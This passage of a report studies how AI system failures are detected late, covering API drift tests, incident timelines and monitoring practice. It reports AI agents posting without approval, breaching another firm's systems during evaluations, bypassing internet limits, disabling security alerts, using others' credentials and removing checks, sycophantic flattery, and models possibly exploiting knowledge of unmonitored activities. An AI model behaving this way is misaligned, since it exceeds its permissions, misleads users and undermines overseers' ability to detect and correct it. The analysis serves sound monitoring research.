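For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no report in either source. They matched records by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some reports. Even so, an operator relying on these sources would probably have had no early warning for many of the devices. Among the recalled devices with reports, the most common problems concerned how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and unexpected output (10). A device could have several problems. None of the 20 problem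 categories in the analysis is specifically about declining accuracy.

A slow decline is also unlikely to produce a report, because a doctor who sees one wrong prediction can't tell whether errors have become more common. The manufacturer may not know either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. The lack of any report for 826 of the 903 devices is therefore weak evidence that they still work as well as they did at launch.

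Evidence gathered before release is often thin as well. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly all such devices reach the US market by a route that doesn't require prospective testing on people. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. The lack of a study may not be the cause of the higher recall rate, since the two groups differ in other ways.

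### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Hosted language models are easier to observe than models used in hospitals, where the patients change from week to week, in that a tester can send them the same question every day. A lasting change in the answers must then come from the service and not from its users.

The best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. On questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually answered only yes or no.

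The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the model on 500 numbers that were not prime. On these, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". The reply concluded that both had mostly been guessing and that only their usual guess had changed. It also criticised the programming test, which failed correct code if the model had added explanatory text around it.

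The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from a later version of the study, which tested 500 primes and 500 other numbers. The choice of numbers can explain most of the figures' apparent conflict with the reply. The reply used only products of two large primes, while Chen and colleagues drew at random from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those non-primes end in an even digit or 5. A model that answered "not prime" for these and "prime" for everything else would get every prime and about 67% of the other numbers right, or about 84% overall. The March score is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, though this doesn't prove that it relied on the last digit.

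The later version also includes a task whose answers are harder to guess. The models had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which involves repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% between March and June. Telling it to reason step by step improved its accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June. The model may still have been able to do the task with a different prompt, as the reply argues about capabilities in general. But the reply also accepts that a product built on the old behaviour can stop working even if the capability remains.

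The study compared two versions that OpenAI had published under separate names, so it can't show when the behaviour changed or how often such changes happen. *ChatLog* (2023) instead repeated its questions every month, and some of them every day. Chen and colleagues note that *ChatLog* found mostly small shifts, below 5% on common benchmarks.

### Testing whether two services return the same answers

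Many companies host the same openly published models, and some alter them to save money, for example by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization). *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such changes that requires only the service's outputs. The test can compare these with outputs from the original model or from the same service at an earlier date.

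1. The tester sends 25 prompts to both services, about 10 times each, with the usual randomness switched on.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token.
3. It adds the average similarity within each service's answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the services.
4. To find out how large this number can get by chance, it can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

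If two answers from the same service agree in 30% of positions on average, and two answers from different services agree in 25%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 – 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. For identical services, it would be about zero.

In trials with models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the differences, with a 5% false positive rate. It was much weaker when a model had lost only a little numerical precision. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published model. One service's answers differed about as much as GPT-3.5's would have. The size of a difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on programming tasks, so failing the test doesn't show that a service is worse.

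*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to three resellers of commercial models and found that one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official versions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not prove a reseller's service is honest, because the test covers only the questions asked. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheaper test for resellers.

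### How often hosted models change

Running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost about $146 a year per service at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reduces this to $0.14 by using the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens. The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Because the probabilities vary slightly between requests, it compares the average of the latest 24 hourly readings with that of the previous 24. It reports a change only if the difference is large and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference.

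One study followed 189 services from 10 providers, some for more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months (0.86 a year). The rate ranged from 2.2 per service per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. The study observed OpenAI's 19 services for a combined 6.9 years, so their true rate could still be as high as 0.4 a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be especially stable.

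These rates could be too high or too low. Two of the changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the researchers counted them twice. Another probably affected only how the service displayed tokens. However, the strict threshold may have missed small changes, and a gradual change could also escape detection, as with the adapting baselines described earlier. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

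An abrupt change should trigger this monitor within about a day. But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that uses only the model's output. It looks for prompts to which the model gives two different first words about equally often, even with random sampling switched off. A tiny change in the model can make it give only one of those words. An unchanged model would still give the same word three times in a row in a quarter of cases, so the monitor uses several such prompts. The monitor also counts only changes that last at least four days, which delays confirmation but filters out brief disturbances.

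Over 23 days, this monitor found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. At that rate, each service would change about 2.4 times a year, but the researchers had chosen mostly cheap services and used a different rule, so the higher figure isn't evidence that changes have become more common. One of the eight matches a public announcement that Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model on 29 January. Outsiders can rarely check a detected change against a known date.

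A dishonest provider could also evade such monitoring by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model. Ordinary restrictions can interfere too. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheap one-token test there. A monitor that checks only the first token can also miss a change that appears later in the output, such as a setting that makes long answers end sooner.

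## Incident reports: when the problem began and when it was noticed

After an incident, the company involved or a regulator sometimes publishes when the problem began and when someone noticed it. These accounts show how long each stage from onset to containment took, and whether a check beforehand could have prevented the harm. The oldest case here comes from automated trading and involves no AI, but it has the most precise timeline.

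### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to stock exchanges. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, so the old function, once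 activated, would keep sending orders even after completing the customer's order.

The first available signal came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending automatic emails that named the router and the old function. A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The company could therefore have found the fault during the 89 minutes before the costly trading began.

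When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight's main risk monitor gave no automatic alerts, so staff had to spot the problem themselves. The monitor showed positions only after the trades were made, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight took about 45 minutes to contain the problem. It had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. By the end, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades. Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

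Several inexpensive measures could have prevented most or all of the loss. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and monitoring the emails could have revealed the fault before the market opened. The account with the growing position had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. If the position grew steadily, it passed the limit in about one second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all the unwanted trades.

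Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised the firm for making only changes that would prevent the same problem from recurring.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

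OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The first signal came before the release, when some expert testers found that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the company's standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI released the new version and later called this the wrong decision.

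The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a reward during training. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them, whether or not its answers are good for the user. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, so the update's sycophantic answers were policy violations, but no test before release measured sycophancy and no monitor was checking for it.

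After the release, staff spent two days watching user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday, 27 April, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Staff noticed the problem about three days after the release began and fully contained it about five days after.

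A sycophancy test could have stopped the release if OpenAI had been willing to delay it because of a bad result. The company has since added such tests and says it will block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. This will probably delay some harmless updates, because testers' doubts can be mistaken. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. When doubts are vague, a company could keep the update in the small test group while someone investigates, which is less disruptive than cancelling it.

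### Three faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a slower case, in which three separate faults lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. All three were in the software and servers that run the models, not in the models themselves.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers meant for much longer texts. Changes on 25 and 26 August caused two more faults. One occasionally put out-of-place characters into answers, such as Thai script in English text. The other sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made the first fault much worse. At the peak on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

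User complaints alerted Anthropic to the problem. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It did not open an investigation until late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect this with the change made that day.

An example with invented figures shows why the early complaints were hard to interpret. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 5% of answers, and to 10% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises only to 5.04%. This rise would reach two standard errors only after about 1.2 million ratings. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the rate rises to 5.8%, and about 3,000 ratings are enough.

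A monitor that compared ratings for short requests by type of server would need far less data. About 76 ratings from the wrong servers would be enough, and even if only 0.8% of ratings came from those servers, the first 9,500 or so would include that many. Checking the routing directly would be faster still, because if short requests should never go to those servers, a single one that does is enough to show a routing error.

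Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The test results were also noisy, and each fault had different effects on different platforms. Privacy rules made the investigation harder, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

On 2 September, Anthropic reversed the change behind the out-of-place characters, eight days after making it. It began deploying a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began, and finished deploying it across its own platform on 16 September. It removed the third fault from one model on 4 September and, after further user complaints, from Opus 3 on 12 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, recorded the effect on Opus 3 the same day.

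A test for unexpected characters, which Anthropic has since added to its release process, might have caught the second fault before release. The third would have been much harder to catch because it appeared only under certain conditions, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. Even switching on debugging tools could change the result. An earlier workaround had also hidden the underlying error from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause.

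### Three more changes at Anthropic, March and April 2026

Anthropic responded to the 2025 faults by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use. The following spring, users again noticed a decline before the company did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes affecting Claude Code and two related products.

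- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code does by default, to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April, after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its programming worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after 4 days.

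Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. The fault from the second change was hard to reproduce partly because employees weren't using quite the same product as customers. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the fault in most sessions, and an internal experiment also made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

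The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance. The company could have run that test before the release, and now runs a broad set for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

No fault detector would have helped with the first change, because the program worked as intended. Anthropic expected slightly worse answers in exchange for much less waiting, but users preferred the better answers.

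The improvements promised in 2025 concerned the servers that run the models, which worked normally this time. The new problems came from the product built around the models, so these cases aren't evidence that the improvements failed. But they show that monitoring one part of a system can leave similar problems in another part undetected.

### Meta's internal agent, March 2026

In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, so other employees could see company and user data they had no permission to view. They had this access for almost two hours, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave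 the incident its second-highest severity rating.

The agent broke its limits when it posted the answer on the forum, but no data was exposed until the employee acted on it, so the post could have served as a warning. The public accounts leave out how much time passed between the post and the employee's action, who raised the alarm, and what Meta's monitors were checking. The two-hour exposure includes detection, review and containment, so detection alone may have taken much less time.

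A blocking monitor requiring approval before the agent posted anything would have kept the answer private until the engineer had read it. The exposure might still have happened, because the engineer might have approved the answer without noticing the mistake. Meta's spokesperson said the agent did nothing except answer a question, and that the employee could have avoided the incident by making other checks. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned further causes, which it didn't specify.

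A monitor that checks only the agent's own actions could not have stopped the step that exposed the data, because a person took it. A check on that step, such as an automatic test of who would gain access, would also protect against bad advice from a colleague or a website. Meta said nobody mishandled user data, and a source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

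### OpenAI's incidents of July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal security evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen signs of unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the alarm that led OpenAI to uncover the breach came only on 19 July. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning weren't running on those evaluations, and the company later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

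In the September case described earlier, OpenAI's monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### Four causes of lateness

People often noticed these problems before any automatic monitor did. Knight's senior staff saw the growing position on a screen, and Anthropic's users complained before its tests found anything. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could report it in July, three days before OpenAI's alarm. A more sensitive detector would have helped in only some of these cases.

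**No coverage.** The monitor doesn't run on the part of the system where the problem occurs. OpenAI had suitable monitors in July 2026 but did not use them on the evaluations where the problem occurred. Knight checked orders at several earlier stages but had no adequate check on the orders leaving its router. The remedy is to extend the monitor to the part it misses.

A monitor can run in the right place and still miss a problem because it measures something that the problem doesn't change, or even improves. OpenAI's A/B test in 2025 measured whether users liked the new model, and they did. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The remedy is to measure the behaviour that the rules forbid.

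**Signal seen but not escalated.** Someone receives evidence of the problem, but nobody with the authority to act takes it seriously. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and one of its teams saw warning signs in late May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another missed opportunity on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Knight's emails are a more extreme example because nobody acted on them.

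Such decisions can be reasonable at the time, since many alarms are false. One remedy is to decide in advance what staff should do when they can't tell whether an alarm is real. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This limits the harm from hesitation, but each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time interrupts legitimate work.

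In a slow response, the alarm comes early enough but containment takes too long. Knight's staff noticed the problem around the time the market opened, and nearly all the loss resulted from the next 45 minutes of trading. The SEC concluded that the engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies in one of its groups and could have applied the same method to the router. In the September 2026 case, the run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Operators therefore need to test the stopping mechanism as well as the alarm.

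Several causes can combine in one incident. Knight lacked a check on its router, ignored the emails and responded slowly. Correcting any one of these could have prevented much of the loss, so it makes little sense to call one of them the real cause.

### Why staged release didn't help

Staged release is supposed to reveal a problem while it affects few people. Knight, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a form of it, but it didn't prevent these incidents.

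Knight installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme that needed the code didn't start until 1 August, so the fault on the missed server probably had no effect during the staged installation. OpenAI's small test group did use the faulty model, but the company measured the wrong thing. Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, but a small group provides little data. In the thumbs-down example, revealing the fault at its initial size would take over a million ratings, even if ratings from all users were counted.

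A staged release catches a fault only if the fault is active during the early stage, affects something the operator measures, and has an effect large enough to show up in a small group. An operator can improve the chances by deliberately using every new function during that stage. For example, Knight could have sent test orders to each of its eight servers, and the one that hadn't received the new code would have handled them differently.

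### Which incidents become public

Published incidents over-represent monitoring failures because companies seldom report problems they stopped in time. Suppose monitors stop 95 of 100 problems before any harm occurs. If companies publish one of those 95 cases and four of the other five, 80% of the published cases are monitoring failures, although monitoring failed in only 5% of all cases.

These cases became public for reasons connected with the harm or complaints they caused. Knight's loss led to a regulator's investigation. Anthropic published its account after weeks of complaints and noted that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. Journalists learned of the Meta incident from internal documents. The September 2026 case is a partial exception, since OpenAI disclosed an incident that its monitors had caught quickly. Legal duties to report incidents can reduce this selection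 bias, but only for the kinds of incident they cover.

Problems that nobody has noticed are also missing from the public record. Because these have the longest detection delays, the delays in published cases may be shorter than those for all problems. The first bias makes monitors appear to fail more often than they do, while this one can make detection appear faster than it is.

Second-hand reports can also distort the causes. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary based on a news article. The summary attributes the exposure to an agent that gave bad advice and acted without approval, but leaves out the employee who followed the advice. A researcher who relied on it might conclude that the agent changed the access permissions itself, and recommend a monitor that would not have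 stopped the harmful step.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's 97 emails named the fault, but the SEC doesn't say how many other automatic emails the same staff received. If they received thousands a day, most of them harmless, telling them to read every one would not have been practical. OpenAI's finding about its monitors has a similar weakness. During its investigation, the company improved a monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. If it tested the improved version, the result overstates what the monitors would have caught in July.

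Readers can therefore use these cases to learn how delays arise and which checks an operator could add, but not to estimate how often monitoring fails or how long detection typically takes.

### The intervals compared

In the table, onset means when the problem began to affect the system's behaviour in use. For Knight, this is the market opening on 1 August, although the faulty installation took place several days earlier. For Meta, it is the start of the data exposure. For the July 2026 row, onset is counted from the signs in late May, because the time that passed after staff saw them matters more there than the exact start.

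| Incident | First available signal | Onset to alarm | Onset to containment | Main causes of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Emails 89 minutes before the market opened | Almost immediate | About 45 minutes | No coverage, signal not escalated, slow response |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts before release | About 3 days | About 5 days | Wrong measure, signal not escalated |
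| Anthropic, requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | User complaints in early August | About 3 weeks | 30 days to the first fix, 42 days on all of Anthropic's own platform | Wrong measure, no continuous tests on live systems |
| Anthropic, out-of-place characters, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 8 days | No test for such characters |
| Anthropic, dropped words, 2025 | Not published | Not published | 9 or 17 days, depending on the model | Fault hard to reproduce |
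| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, 2026 | User complaints soon after the change | Not published | 34 days | Users' preferences misjudged |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, 2026 | Not published | Not published | 15 days | Employees used a different version |
| Claude Code, shorter answers, 2026 | Not published | Not published | 4 days | Tests too narrow |
| Meta's internal agent, 2026 | The unapproved forum post, before the exposure | Not published | Almost 2 hours | Not published |
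| OpenAI, July 2026 | Signs seen in late May | About 8 weeks | Staff began stopping the evaluations on the day of the alarm | No coverage, signal not escalated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | Within 15 minutes | Just under 3 hours | Slow response |

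## Surveys, outside reviews and legal duties on monitoring in practice

Published incidents show how monitoring failed at a few companies, but little about how organisations usually monitor their systems. The broadest study of usual practice is Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for NIST (NIST AI 800-4).

### Who took part in the NIST study

NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 staff from US federal agencies, another had 26 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and the third had 157 participants. These figures add up to 216, but the study reports over 250. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. They did the same with passages from 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from reference lists and participants' suggestions.

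At the largest workshop, where participants could choose several roles, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as working for organisations that deploy or distribute AI systems. The result is a good list of problems specialists know about, but how often a problem came up doesn't measure how common it is in companies.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The last column gives one problem from each that can delay detection.

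| Category | What it checks | A cause of late detection |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Some declines show up only in long-term records, which need extra logging |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides a steady service | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and how good and transparent its outputs are | Users ignore feedback requests or find reporting too much work |
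| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules | Many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in each single case |

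The workshops and the papers both covered operational and compliance monitoring least. Workshop participants discussed security less than the papers did, but human factors more. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected human factors. Such neglect would matter for detection delay, because users' complaints were the first signal in several of the incidents described earlier.

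The categories also differ in what people find difficult. For functionality, participants mostly wanted better methods, such as ways to detect that a model has become outdated. For compliance, the main difficulty was deciding what to check, which a better detector won't solve.

### Obstacles at each stage

Some obstacles in the study prevent an operator from receiving any signal. Employees may use AI services through personal accounts that the employer can't see. A company that passes data to another firm's application often doesn't know what the application does with it. Vendors also add AI features to existing products, sometimes before the customer has worked out how to monitor them.

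Other obstacles delay alerts. Participants asked for thresholds that would automatically trigger a review or a correction, and the lack of standard metrics was a complaint in several papers. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to get. For example, an operator might track response times closely because the server already records them, but not measure whether the answers are right.

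After an alarm, it may be unclear who should respond. One participant asked who can act on a finding at all. If a hospital discovers that a model it bought has become less accurate, it can stop using the model, but only the vendor can repair it, and the contract may not require a quick repair. Containment is hardest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

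A company may also learn too late about a problem another company has already had. The literature describes no central body that collects reports of AI flaws, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. Participants didn't know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability.

The study leaves open how often operators should test. If an operator tests a system once a month, a problem that begins at a random time will be present for about 15 days on average before the next test, plus any delay in the test itself. Weekly tests reduce this to three or four days but cost about four times as much. Also testing after every update is efficient, but it helps only with changes the operator knows about.

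### How many systems anyone monitors

Rao and colleagues don't estimate what share of deployed AI systems are monitored by their operators. Workshops with invited specialists can't provide this figure, because organisations that don't monitor their systems have little reason to send anyone.

An ordinary survey of companies would have a milder form of the same bias. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies monitor their models. If 30% of these answer a survey but only 10% of the others do, the survey receives 120 answers from companies that monitor and 60 from companies that don't. The share of companies that monitor would then appear to be 67% instead of 40%. A larger survey with the same response rates would have the same error, but its estimate would look more precise.

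Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. A company that checks only whether its service is running could truthfully say that it monitors its AI. It would be more useful to ask which behaviour the company measures, how long the last real problem went unnoticed, and who can switch the system off. The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite for US health tools has a related weakness, because it counts monitoring plans whether or not anyone carries them out.

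### What monitoring costs

Participants in the NIST workshops named cost as a reason to monitor less, especially for agents that work on long tasks. Rao and colleagues list computing, specialist staff and human review among the costs but give no amounts. They also report that vendors have little reason to build monitoring that their customers won't pay for.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August 2026 while preparing material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth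 incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four serious incidents and no others. At 10 minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 770 people at 2,000 hours each. Automatic review makes a search of this size possible, but the result depends on the first scan as well as Claude's judgment, because Claude would not have seen an incident that left none of the signs the scan looked for.

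The search also depended on Anthropic having kept the records, and keeping records can conflict with privacy. Logs of what people ask an AI system may contain medical or financial details, and a company can't always legally share them with an outside investigator. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. Some monitoring tools therefore show staff only summaries of many conversations. These summaries protect users and can show a general trend, but a summary of 10,000 conversations is unlikely to reveal the one in which an agent sent a file to the wrong person.

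Different firms also hold different parts of the evidence. The developer knows when it updated the model, the hosting company has the server logs, and the organisation using the system sees what happened afterwards. If a bank's loan model starts to reject more applicants after an update by its supplier, the bank may not know about the update and the supplier won't know about the rejections. Each would need the other's data to find the cause quickly. Rao and colleagues found that trade secrets, legal risk and promises to business customers all discourage such sharing.

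### What a developer can learn from real use

A developer that hosts its own models has more of this evidence than most. In December 2026, OpenAI described how it combines fixed tests, observation of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Observation covers tasks that no tester would have thought of. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

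OpenAI also lists the limits of such observation, which covers only the work that users give the model and the failures that monitors can recognise. A new model may appear safer only because its users have set it easier tasks. Results from OpenAI's own researchers may not apply to other users. When a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done without it.

Rare failures take a long time to appear. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, an operator needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance that it happens at least once. At 50,000 runs a day, that takes about 60 days. If the monitor recognises only half of such failures, the operator needs about 120 days for the same chance of an alarm.

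The company compares models by giving them the same past conversations, with identifying details removed, and letting each continue from the same point. For agents, another language model simulates the results of tool calls, using a copy of the files and the recorded calls. An operator could use this method before an update to see how the new version behaves on familiar tasks, which would shorten the cold start described earlier. However, errors in the simulated results can allow the model being tested to detect that the situation is artificial.

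That could change its behaviour, though not always in the expected direction. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for ranking models. However, a test's failure rate could be well above or below the rate in practice.

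The agents that search for misbehaviour can change the task and try again until something goes wrong. They have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. This finds rare failures faster than waiting for them to occur. But because the agents look for the conditions that cause failures, their results don't show how often those conditions occur in ordinary work.

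### What outside reviewers could conclude

Outsiders usually have to rely on what a company writes about its own monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) An appendix to the report describes the company's after-the-fact monitoring separately from its blocking measures.

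In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low rating was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods used would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

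Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

A review of this kind can find a weak argument or missing evidence, but it can't measure how many violations a monitor misses. To measure that, a reviewer would have to insert known violations into the records, run the monitor on them and count the alarms. The result would cover only the kinds of violation inserted.

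The absence of serious incidents may also reassure reviewers. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The review also mentions some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and METR suspected there might be more.

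An absence of incidents is stronger evidence of safety when monitoring is more likely to catch problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If monitoring had an 80% chance of revealing it by now, finding nothing lowers the probability of a problem to about 2%, compared with about 8% if monitoring had only a 20% chance of revealing it.

Anthropic's Risk Report gives two reasons to doubt the higher figure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on ai.rud.is, says the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Kumari's press account, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, highlights the report's caveat that models may understand how the company monitors them better than its researchers believe. A model that knew which activities nobody checked could misbehave in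 those activities without setting off an alarm.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Laws can require companies to monitor their AI systems instead of relying on their incentives to do so. The EU AI Act places its main monitoring duties on the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, which it calls providers. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices.

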